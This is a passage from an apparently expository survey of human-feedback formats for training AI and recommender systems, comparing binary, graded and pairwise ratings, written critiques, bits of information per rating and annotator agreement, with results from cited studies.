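| Average result for A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Variance | 0.96 | 4.84 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| Chance of the wrong order after 100 comparisons | About 2.1% | About 3.5% |

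Grading doubles the average but multiplies the variance by five, so the graded method would need 26% more comparisons to be as accurate as the binary one.

In this example, people who prefer B are just as likely to call the difference big as people who prefer A. Xu and colleagues build this into their model by assuming that the difference in utility affects which item wins but, once the winner is fixed, has no effect on the grade. The grades are therefore noise, and discarding them loses no information. The counting method does worse because it includes this noise, while a learner that knew the model would ignore the grades.

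Grades do carry information if people use cut-points. In the earlier example with a true difference of 1, raters chose "much better" 5.7 times as often as "much worse", but "slightly better" only 2.6 times as often as "slightly worse". A strong verdict was therefore more likely to be right, but the counting method benefits from this only if the points are well chosen. The graded totals are a little more reliable than the binary ones if a strong verdict earns 2 points and a slight one earns 1, but a little less reliable if a strong verdict earns 3. Ordinal regression avoids this problem because it doesn't need fixed point values.

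Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the opposite assumption. They treat each label as an estimate of the share of people who prefer an answer, and assume that the estimates are right on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Binary labels of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also choose a tie, scored as 0.5, and they choose A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind never increase, and can reduce, a standard measure of how easily a reward model fits noise.

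They tested this by generating the labels with a large reward model, so that their assumption held. On RewardBench, which differed from the training data, a small Llama model picked the better answer 76.7% of the time after training on binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the three results were within half a percentage point.

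Liu and colleagues suggest bringing real annotators closer to the assumption by defining "slightly better" in the instructions to mean that 75% of people would prefer the answer. This gives everyone the same cut-points, but the labels then measure how many people would prefer an answer rather than how much better it is. Fixing a typo and correcting a dangerous dose would both earn the top label, because nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer.

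Xu and colleagues also tested their result on real film ratings from MovieLens. They took pairs of popular films, used 70% of the users who had rated both to decide which film people preferred, and predicted the preferences of the other 30%. Counting which film each user rated higher gave more accurate predictions than adding up the differences in stars. This may be partly because people use the scale differently. Adding up stars gives a user who rates films from 1 to 5 more influence than one who never goes below 3, while counting which film each user rated higher gives them equal influence. A developer can find out whether grades are informative by checking whether a second annotator reverses "much better" judgments less often than "slightly better" ones.

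All of Xu and colleagues' tests measure whether a method puts items in the right order, so a method can score perfectly without learning how far apart the items are. Counting wins would therefore not help the hospital or the greeting-card company choose a model.

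## Written critique

Thumbs, comparisons and scores record how good someone finds an answer, but not why. A written critique can include the reason, which often determines what a learner should try next.

Suppose a chatbot is asked whether someone can take paracetamol after ibuprofen. It answers "Yes, but check with a pharmacist first", and two reviewers each give it a thumbs down. One finds the answer too cautious and the other not cautious enough, so they would judge the chatbot's next answers in opposite ways.

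| | Reviewer who wants less caution | Reviewer who wants more caution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | "A healthy adult doesn't need a pharmacist for this." | "It should ask about liver disease before saying yes." |
| Next answer: "Yes." | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
| Next answer: a list of conditions that make the drugs unsafe | Thumbs down | Thumbs up |

A learner that receives only a thumbs down can't tell how to change the answer. More ratings would show whether a reviewer dislikes caution if the developer varied caution separately from everything else. But cautious answers also tend to be long, and if caution and length always go together in the data, no number of ratings can show which one the reviewer dislikes.

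A reviewer can also point to the faulty sentence, suggest a replacement, or state a condition that would change her verdict. A condition such as "This is fine for an adult but not for a child" applies to prompts she has never seen.

*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in recommender systems. One system offers finance books to a fantasy reader, and another offers her fantasy books she has already read. Both may get the same low reward, although the first should recommend books in her favourite genres and the second should recommend books in those genres that she hasn't read.

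### Ruling out hypotheses

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyses how quickly a learner can improve using comments alone. The learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as an answer to a question, and receives text in return. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees.

The learner starts with a set of *hypotheses*, each detailed enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback that action would receive. For a film service, a hypothesis might describe a user who enjoys recent fantasy films. A *verifier* then checks each hypothesis against each comment and penalizes the hypothesis if they conflict. If a hypothesis passes every check, no comment has contradicted it so far, but it could still be false.

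Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads. If the feedback is "match", the verifier rules out 0, because such a coin never lands heads. If it is "miss", all three probabilities remain possible. A fuller comment, such as "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails", would count against 0.5.

The learner can find the best action without identifying the true hypothesis. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, stops exploring once a single action is best under every remaining hypothesis, just as the booking assistant could choose a train without knowing the exact value of *b*. Until then, HELiX tries the action with the highest reward under any single remaining hypothesis.

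The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how hard a problem is for such a learner. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which each action's reward could still surprise the learner, meaning that two hypotheses fit all the feedback on the earlier actions but disagree noticeably about that reward. The dimension is small if a few comments are enough to determine the rewards, and infinite if the comments are random text.

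Xu and colleagues prove that the reward HELiX loses over $T$ attempts grows roughly in proportion to $T^{3/4}$ and to the square root of this dimension. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks slowly, and reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many attempts. They also prove that if comments reflect differences in reward at least as reliably as the rewards themselves would, the dimension is no larger than for a learner that sees the rewards.

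### An example with five steps

The type of comment can matter a great deal. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a learner must find a hidden solution of $L$ steps, each chosen from $S$ options. If $L = 5$ and $S = 10$, only one of the 100,000 possible solutions is correct.

| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
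| Position of the first mistake | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The full correct solution | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a solution has five steps, with ten options for each. With pass-or-fail feedback, each failure rules out only the solution the learner just tried. If the feedback gives the position of the first mistake, the learner can change step one until the mistake moves to a later step, then do the same for each remaining step. Each step takes at most ten attempts, so the whole solution takes at most 50. If each comment also corrects the first mistake, the learner gets at least one more step right each time and needs about five comments. A full demonstration gives the learner the solution immediately.

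Most of this improvement doesn't require text. The position of the first mistake is a number from 1 to 5, so a reviewer could report it on a five-point scale if she and the learner agreed to use the scale that way. A pass-or-fail verdict is also one of the least informative scores possible, so the example doesn't show that critiques are better than well-designed ratings.

All four kinds of feedback eventually lead to the correct solution here, so the critique only saves time. In the example of the two reviewers, a critique could reveal something that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might never show.

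### When comments mislead

Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to interpret text correctly. The learner must work out the rewards each hypothesis implies, and the verifier must detect when a comment conflicts with a hypothesis. The feedback must also be *unbiased*, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well as any other, so occasional misreadings do no lasting harm if they average out.

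Suppose a reviewer rejects answers because she dislikes their politics but, out of politeness, writes that they are too long. The hypothesis that she dislikes long answers fits her comments better than the truth does, so more such comments make the learner more confident in the wrong explanation.

Xu and colleagues also calculate how imperfect interpretation affects their bound on the loss. If the verifier's average error is at most $\Delta$, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ for every attempt, and more data does not remove this term. Because of the square root, making the verifier 100 times more accurate reduces the term only tenfold.

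The researchers tested HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposing the hypotheses. HELiX earned more reward than the same model did when it proposed one hypothesis and acted on it. The feedback was always truthful, so the experiments didn't test what happens when people give misleading reasons.

### Training on revised answers

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early way to train on critiques, in which a model revises its answer using a person's comment and then learns to imitate the best revision. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that in the common version of this approach, the model imitates successful revisions but learns nothing from unsuccessful ones.

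They propose two alternatives for systems that have critiques during training but must answer without them afterwards. One of these, *self-distillation*, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. A judge writes a critique of each answer, and the model revises each answer with the critique in view.
3. The developer calculates each revision's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts.
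4. If the result is positive, training makes the revision more likely as a direct reply to the original question. If it is negative, training makes the revision less likely.

If two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are correct, each revision scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the developer compared the revisions only with one another, they would all score 0, and the model would learn nothing from critiques that had fixed every mistake.

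In the other method, *feedback prediction*, the model also learns to predict the judge's critiques of its answers. It can later critique and revise its own work without a judge.

Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared their methods with ordinary GRPO, which trains only on rewards, and with a version of GRPO that shows the model a critique before a second attempt and rewards both attempts. The table gives results for first attempts, made without a critique. The last row is a score from 1 to 10.

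| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| School competition mathematics | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Showing the model critiques did little to improve its first attempts on these tasks unless training also transferred the improvements to those attempts. The content of the critiques also mattered, since self-distillation worked less well on both the logic puzzles and the mathematics when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence marking the answer only as correct or incorrect. But the judge was almost 30 times the size of the learner, so its critiques may also have passed on skills that the learner lacked.

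*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of critique. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. It then retried those questions with each kind of critique. It solved 7.1% when told only that its answer was wrong, 6.9% when also given the correct final answer, and 55.4% when given a step-by-step critique written by another model.

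The training method, Critique-GRPO, has the model revise its answers only when all its first attempts at a question fail. It then adds some of the revisions, preferably correct ones, to the original answers and trains the model on the mixture. The table shows the average share of questions answered correctly across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Training method | Average correct |
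|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| GRPO with several terms removed from its formula | 42.7% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% |

Critiques account for only part of the improvement over GRPO. Starting from the 42.7% version, Zhang and colleagues added the other changes one at a time. Including one randomly chosen revision, written with a step-by-step critique, raised the average by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving more weight to correct revisions that the model would rarely have produced on its own. This gain isn't independent of the critiques, because the weighting applies to revisions. The gap of about 2.5 points between step-by-step critiques and the word "incorrect" is a better measure of what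 the explanation adds. This comparison is still imperfect, because the step-by-step version also took its rewards from the critic's verdict instead of an answer key.

A stronger critic isn't always necessary. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 68.1% after training on critiques of its own answers, compared with 68.3% with the standard step-by-step critiques and 63.8% with GRPO. A model may be able to find a mistake in its own algebra, but it needs to hear from a particular reviewer to learn what she wants.

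Both papers' methods also use critiques mainly to find better answers. The reward still determines which answers the model is trained to give more often. If the reward gives too little weight to something people care about, a critique can help the model get a higher reward without correcting that weight.

### Replacing the text with a number

Researchers can find out what text adds by converting the same feedback into simpler signals. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight simulated tasks, such as parking a car and putting a lid on a box. The learner had a few expert demonstrations and many of mixed quality. A program labelled each action by choosing phrases about progress on the task, whether the action was good, and how to correct the movement.

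Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict these labels, then trained the controller to choose actions that the model would label the same way as the expert's action. In other versions, they reduced the text to a single reward or to three categories, one for each part of the label. They tested a simple controller and a *diffusion* controller, which produces an action by gradually removing random noise. The table gives average success rates over the eight tasks.

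| Extra signal | Simple controller | Diffusion controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 79% |
| Single reward | 73% | 78% |
| Three categories | 74% | 79% |
| Text | 79% | 83% |

Text did best on average, but its advantage over categories is uncertain. With the simple controller, more than half of that advantage came from one task, hammering a nail. On the task with the box, categories did slightly better than text (82% against 80%). Results on individual tasks also varied considerably between training runs. A form with a separate field for each kind of fault may therefore be a reasonable substitute for free text when a few kinds cover most cases.

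The meaning of the labels mattered for the simple controller. On the box task, it succeeded 80% of the time with correct labels but only 56% when the researchers shuffled them, about the same as with no labels. It succeeded 68% of the time with correct but wordier labels and 55% with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini, whose advice on movement matched the program's only 19% of the time. Fluent feedback therefore helps little if it describes the wrong correction.

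### Simulated reviews for recommendations

Chen and colleagues tested verbal feedback in a recommender system, using purchase and review data from Amazon. Their method, VerRec, first recommends several items. A language model then plays the user and writes a rating and a short review of each item, based on the user's past reviews and other people's reviews of the item. The recommender revises its suggestions, and training rewards it for finding the item the user actually chose next.

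In one example, the user has read *The Hobbit* and two Harry Potter books, and the system suggests *Twilight*. The simulated user asks for "less romance and more adventure", so the system suggests *The Lightning Thief* instead.

The table shows how often the user's next item was among the top ten suggestions. Both systems started from the same partly trained model.

| Products | Rewards only | Rewards and simulated reviews |
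|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones and accessories | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Baby products | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Books | 5.9% | 6.2% |

The improvement depended on detailed feedback that fitted the user. When Chen and colleagues replaced the reviews with "I like it" or "I do not like it", the system performed about as well as it did with no feedback. It performed worse than it did with no feedback when they gave it feedback simulated for a different user.

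VerRec also had more information than the system it was compared with, because the simulated user could draw on the text of real reviews. Some of the improvement may have come from that information rather than from the critique format. The simulated ratings were off by 0.6 to 0.8 stars on average, depending on the product. Chen and colleagues leave tests with feedback from real users to future work.

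### Critiques written by people

Human critiques are expensive, so most comparison datasets don't include them. An exception is HelpSteer3, in which people explained why they preferred one chatbot answer to another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to study reward models that write a critique before they pick the better answer.

These models often picked the right answer for a different reason from the human reviewer's. In one example, a person preferred an answer about the French Revolution because the other contained historical errors. The reward model picked the same answer, but rated both as accurate and gave the preferred answer's structure as the reason. A learner that adopted this reason would pick the wrong answer when the better-organised one was inaccurate.

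By Wang and colleagues' measure, 26% of the correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measure counts a critique as flawed if its main points overlap too little with the human's, so it can also penalise a good reason that the human didn't mention.

Wang and colleagues then gave reward models a bonus during training when they both picked the right answer and wrote a critique that matched the main points of the human one. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, predicted people's choices better than when trained on the choices alone.

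Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, found that it matters how much of the critique the learner keeps. They trained reward models on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. In their method, a helper model learns from the human critiques to write a checklist of points that a good critique of each pair should cover. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique, and calculates

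$$\text{score} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique with two matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 4/7, or 0.57. A correct verdict earns a larger reward if the critique scores higher. When every attempt reaches the wrong verdict, the reward model sees the marked checklist and tries again.

The table shows average accuracy at picking the better answer across seven benchmarks.

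| Training signal | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Match with human critique as one number, on the 12,000 pairs alone | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Wang and colleagues' method, on all pairs | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Checklist, on all pairs | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Reducing the critiques to one number was barely better than using the choices alone, although the version in the third row came close with a fifth of the comparisons. The checklist added about three points to the accuracy of both models. Some of this gain may be due to Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model that turned the human critiques into the checklists the helper learned from.

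Two of the benchmarks concern writing quality, which has no answer key. The checklist raised the smaller model's accuracy from 63.3% with choices alone to 65.7% on one, and from 56.1% to 61.2% on the other. This suggests that human critiques can help with questions of taste, but the benchmarks test only whether the model can identify the answer people prefer, not whether it learned how much better that answer is.

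*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) comes closer to the question of what people value. In studies with 30 participants, a language model led each person through a conversation in which they criticised an AI agent's behaviour and reflected on what they wanted from it. A second language model read the conversation and judged new behaviour on that person's behalf. Its judgements were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective conversation.

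This is direct evidence, though from a small group, that people's explanations can help a system predict their individual judgements. It also fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that people construct preferences from reasons. If the participants formed some of their preferences during the conversation, different questions might have led them to different preferences.

### Checking the reasons

Wang et al. and Li et al. treat a person's critique as the correct explanation of her choice. But people can be mistaken about their own reasons or unwilling to give them. A reviewer may call an answer unclear when her real objection is to its conclusion. If an interface requires both a choice and an explanation, she may choose at random and then invent a reason.

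A developer can test a reviewer's stated reason by changing only the feature it mentions. Suppose a reviewer rejects ten answers as too long. The developer shortens them without removing anything important and asks her to judge them again. If she approves nine, length was probably the problem, but if she approves only two, the learner shouldn't conclude that shorter answers will satisfy her.

The model that interprets a critique can also introduce mistakes. If a reviewer writes "make this safer", one model may add warnings and another may remove the dose. Either change would reflect the model's interpretation of "safer", and the reviewer might have wanted neither.

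Experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used shuffled feedback, which suggests a way to check for this. A developer can ask the model to predict a reviewer's later verdicts once with her comments, once with a stranger's and once with none. If the predictions are equally accurate in all three cases, the model is relying on its own assumptions and learning nothing from her comments.

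### Trade-offs that nobody states

Even an honest and well-understood critique may not be enough to choose between models. The hospital and the greeting-card company could both write "this dose is wrong" about one answer and "this poem is dull" about another. Both comments are accurate, but they don't show how many dull poems each organisation would accept to avoid one wrong dose.

A written critique can convey how much worse one mistake is than another if the reviewer states it. For example, "I would accept a hundred dull poems to avoid one wrong dose" distinguishes a hospital from a company that would accept only two. Vaguer language helps less because reviewers may have different thresholds for calling a mistake "serious", as they do for "much better" in a graded comparison.

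For a stated trade-off to affect training, the developer also has to build it into the reward. Song et al. and Zhang et al. trained models on mathematics and gave the same reward for a correct answer on every question. Even if a critic wrote that one question mattered a hundred times as much as another, their methods would give both the same weight.

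## Measuring annotator noise and the information in a label

A format may let people express everything the learner needs and still be a poor choice if they use it inconsistently or slowly. Information theory uses *bits* to measure how much the learner gains from a label. One bit is the gain from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a format allows $k$ messages, one label carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits.

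| Format | Possible messages | Most bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a forced choice | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison with a tie button | 3 | 1.6 |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.3 |
| Ten-point rating | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |

The information in a written critique has no practical limit. Ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry about 100 bits, although many of those bits would reflect only the reviewer's choice of wording.

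Labels rarely carry as much information as their format allows. If users give a thumbs up 90% of the time, the learner can already guess most of their labels, so even a perfectly consistent user supplies only 0.47 bits per click on average. The number of bits also doesn't measure whether the information is useful for the learner's decision. The traveller's ranking of three outcomes could carry up to 2.6 bits and still leave the assistant unable to choose a train, while her yes-or-no answer to the right question about a gamble carries at most 1 bit and is enough for it to choose.

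### How noise reduces the information

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a person's preference $V$ and her rating $R$, it is

$$I(V;R) = \sum_{v}\sum_{r} P(v,r)\,\log_2\frac{P(v,r)}{P(v)\,P(r)}$$

Here $P(v,r)$ is the probability that preference $v$ and rating $r$ occur together, and $P(v)P(r)$ is what that probability would be if ratings were independent of preferences. In that case the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the ratings carry no information about preferences.

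Suppose a user likes half of all films, dislikes the rest, and presses the wrong thumb 10% of the time. She likes a film and gives it a thumbs up in 45% of cases, compared with 25% if she clicked at random. Summing the mutual information terms for the four combinations of liking and clicking gives 0.53 bits per click. Without errors, each click would provide 1 bit, so a 10% error rate removes almost half the information.

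A developer can't calculate this for real users, because nobody observes $V$. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, estimate a lower limit by having people rate the same items twice. If the two ratings are related only because both depend on the same preference, then

$$I(R_1;R_2) \le I(V;R)$$

The second rating has its own noise, so the first can't carry more information about the second than about the preference behind both. In the example, two clicks on the same film disagree 18% of the time and share 0.32 bits, which is less than the 0.53 bits that each click carries about the preference.

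### Bits per rating and per hour

Kluver and colleagues applied the method to film ratings from *Is seeing believing?*, a 2003 study in which people used three scales: thumbs, −3 to 3 with no zero, and five stars with half stars. To estimate bits per second, they combined the results with rating times from Sparling and Sen's *Rating* (2011). The hourly figures below follow from those estimates.

| Scale | Ceiling | Bits per rating | Bits per second | Ratings per hour | Bits per hour |
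|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.0 | 0.423 | 0.108 | 920 | 390 |
| 6 points | 2.6 | 0.825 | – | – | – |
| 10 points | 3.3 | 0.813 | 0.188 | 830 | 680 |

Kluver and colleagues don't report how quickly people rate on the 6-point scale. If its speed falls between those of the other two scales, an hour of rating yields roughly 690 to 760 bits.

The finer scales carry about twice as much information per rating as thumbs up/down, but a 10-point scale is no better than a 6-point one. In the researchers' simulations, adding options also helped only up to a limit, which was lower when ratings were noisier, because an extra option adds no information if users can't reliably tell it from the next one.

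The hourly figures combine the noise of one group of users with the speed of another, recorded years apart, but this probably doesn't change the ranking. The 2-point figure implies 3.9 seconds per rating, so thumbs would have the higher hourly figure only if a 10-point rating took more than 7.5 seconds. Even the 100-point slider that Sparling and Sen tested took 5.1 seconds per film.

The estimate of bits per rating depends on what Kluver and colleagues call two big assumptions. The first is that a person's two ratings of the same item are related only through her preference. If she remembers her first rating and repeats it, the method overestimates the information and no longer gives a lower limit. Anything else that pushes both ratings the same way, such as a predicted score on the page, has a similar effect. The second is that her preference stays the same between the two ratings. If it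 changes, the method treats the change as noise and underestimates the information.

They also define a preference as a tendency to behave consistently, so any stable habit counts as one, including scoring harshly or consistently misunderstanding the question. If the calculation pools all users, some of the 0.8 bits may therefore describe how people use the scale rather than which films they like.

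The ideal experiment would assign users to different scales at random, have each user rate the same films twice, and time them. Kluver and colleagues proposed this experiment and noted that nobody had yet run it. Using ratings of jokes, they studied the predictions a system can make from each scale. Predictions were most informative when the system learned from a 10-point scale. They concluded that rating with thumbs up or down saves users time but gives them less useful predictions.

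### How much film ratings vary

Many people rate the same film differently on different occasions. In an experiment described in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35% were consistent throughout. About half used two different scores for the same trailer, and 15% used three or more.

On a five-star scale, a user's repeated ratings of the same film typically differ by about 0.6 to 0.8 stars. If both ratings are equally noisy, each differs from her average opinion by about 0.4 to 0.6 stars. Even a system that predicted her average opinion exactly would miss her next rating by that much, so improvements in a recommender's predictions can be hard to detect if they are smaller than this.

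Better interfaces can reduce the noise. Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues found in *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy* that people rated more consistently when the page showed examples to compare with the item they were rating. The examples in effect add a comparison to each rating.

### Time and effort

Sparling and Sen had 348 people rate films they remembered and product reviews they had to read first. Each person used several of four rating scales, and together they gave 12,847 ratings.

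| | "Like" button | Thumbs | Five stars | 100-point slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per film | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Seconds per product review | 13.6 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| Share of items rated | 39% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The difference in time between thumbs and five stars was not statistically significant, and people liked the stars best. People used the "like" button on fewer items because it gave them no way to express dislike.

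The times in the table are averages over all the items on a page, including those that people skipped. People rated only 56% of the films, so a rating took longer on average than the table shows, and the hourly totals above are too high. If people skipped equally often on both scales, the 10-point scale would still yield more information, at roughly 380 bits an hour compared with 220 for the 2-point scale.

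Sparling and Sen also measured mental effort. A button in the corner of the screen turned red at a random moment, and people had to click it as soon as they noticed. People who are concentrating hard should notice it later. People clicked it slightly sooner when rating with the "like" button than with the other three scales, but the results for those three were inconclusive.

People took longest over items in the middle of a scale. On the five-star scale, reviews rated three stars took about 2.5 seconds longer than reviews rated one star. People also got faster with practice, going from 12.5 seconds per item on the first page to 8.4 on the fourth, so a short trial will underestimate how fast experienced annotators work.

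A slower rating format adds proportionally less time when items take longer to read. The slider took 31% longer than thumbs for films but only 10% longer for reviews. An annotator who spends two minutes checking a chatbot's answer would lose almost no time by rating it on a five- or ten-point scale instead of a two-point one. The speed advantage of thumbs matters mainly for ordinary users, who have already read the answer.

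### Scores turned into comparisons

A developer who has scores can turn them into comparisons by checking which score is higher. Under the *data-processing inequality*, the theorem behind Kluver and colleagues' lower limit, processing data can't add information about the thing the data describe, so these comparisons can't be more informative than the scores. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons that annotators make directly, so it doesn't establish that scores are always at least as good as comparisons.

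Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They designed seven tasks and gave each to 100 workers. They randomly assigned each worker either to answer every question with a number or to pick the question with the larger answer from each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons between consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error.

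| Task | Errors, direct comparisons | Errors, converted scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
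| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than the order of two scores on every task. In the distance task, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, so each one carried about 0.34 bits if either distance was equally likely to be the longer one. The order of two scores was wrong 46% of the time and carried less than 0.01 bits.

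This doesn't contradict the theorem, which would apply only if people compared two distances by estimating each in miles and then checking which number was larger. Shah and colleagues argue that people don't work this way. A worker may have no idea how many miles separate Boston from Chicago or Dallas from Denver, but she can picture a map and see which pair is further apart. Her comparison is a new measurement that uses knowledge her scores don't reflect. Two scores also contain two separate errors, and if she writes "1,000 miles" for both pairs, the scores don't show which distance she thinks is longer.

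The times are for whole tasks, not individual answers, and a worker who looks at questions in pairs may have fewer answers to give. The advantage in accuracy was also smallest for taglines, at 2 percentage points, and was only 5 points for search results. These two tasks most resemble judging a chatbot's answers.

### When noisier scores are still better

Lower noise doesn't settle the choice, because a score can also carry information about size. Shah and colleagues compared how well each format recovers the underlying numbers under Thurstone's bell-curve model. Suppose there are $d$ items and $n$ answers, and let $\sigma_c$ be the typical error in a score. The best achievable squared error per item is then

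$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons with noise $\sigma_o$, the error lies between two multiples of $d\,\sigma_o^2/n$. The multiples depend on how far apart the items are relative to the noise, but not on $d$ or $n$. A larger budget therefore reduces the error of both formats at the same rate and doesn't change which format is better.

The theorem doesn't show where the balance lies, because the upper multiple is at least 400,000 times the lower one. Shah and colleagues instead recommend measuring the noise in a pilot, by collecting a few answers in each format to questions with known answers.

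They tried both comparisons and scores on three of their tasks, using answers from five workers at a time. Comparisons put the items in a better order in all three. They also gave smaller squared errors in the estimates for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and piano notes (0.44 against 0.51), while scores did slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.35 against 0.36). But before measuring these errors, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, like the true values. This supplied the zero point and the unit, which comparisons can't provide.

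A more recent experiment, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested both formats on questions of taste. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured how similar the rankings were with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. $W$ was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

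For each quality, an expert gave 50 scores but judged 612 pairs, so each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons and many of the expert's mistakes could cancel out. Zhao, Lin and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. However, scoring 50 paintings on a five-point scale produces many ties, so the coarse scale may explain some of this advantage.

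Comparisons can also be more vulnerable to irrelevant features than separate scores are. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges by adding a distracting feature to one of the answers. The models changed their verdicts more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. People may behave differently, but the result shows why a developer should test for bias as well as noise, since judges who are swayed by the same feature can agree with each other and still be wrong.

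### Agreement between people

Annotation projects usually report agreement instead of bits. The simplest measure, the share of identical labels, can be misleading. If two annotators each give a thumbs up 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of answers by chance. *Kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two annotators agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when each annotator labels only some of the items. All three are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

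Figures from recent language-model research vary widely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains graded comparisons of chatbot answers. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels, including two kinds of tie, in a task the paper describes as objectively decidable. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters compare dialogues about dementia care. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two chatbot answers were. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways.

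| Format | What people judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | Chatbot answers | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |
| Comparison with two kinds of tie | Objective task | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 |
| Comparison | Dementia-care dialogues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 |
| Graded comparison | Translations | Alpha | 0.24 |
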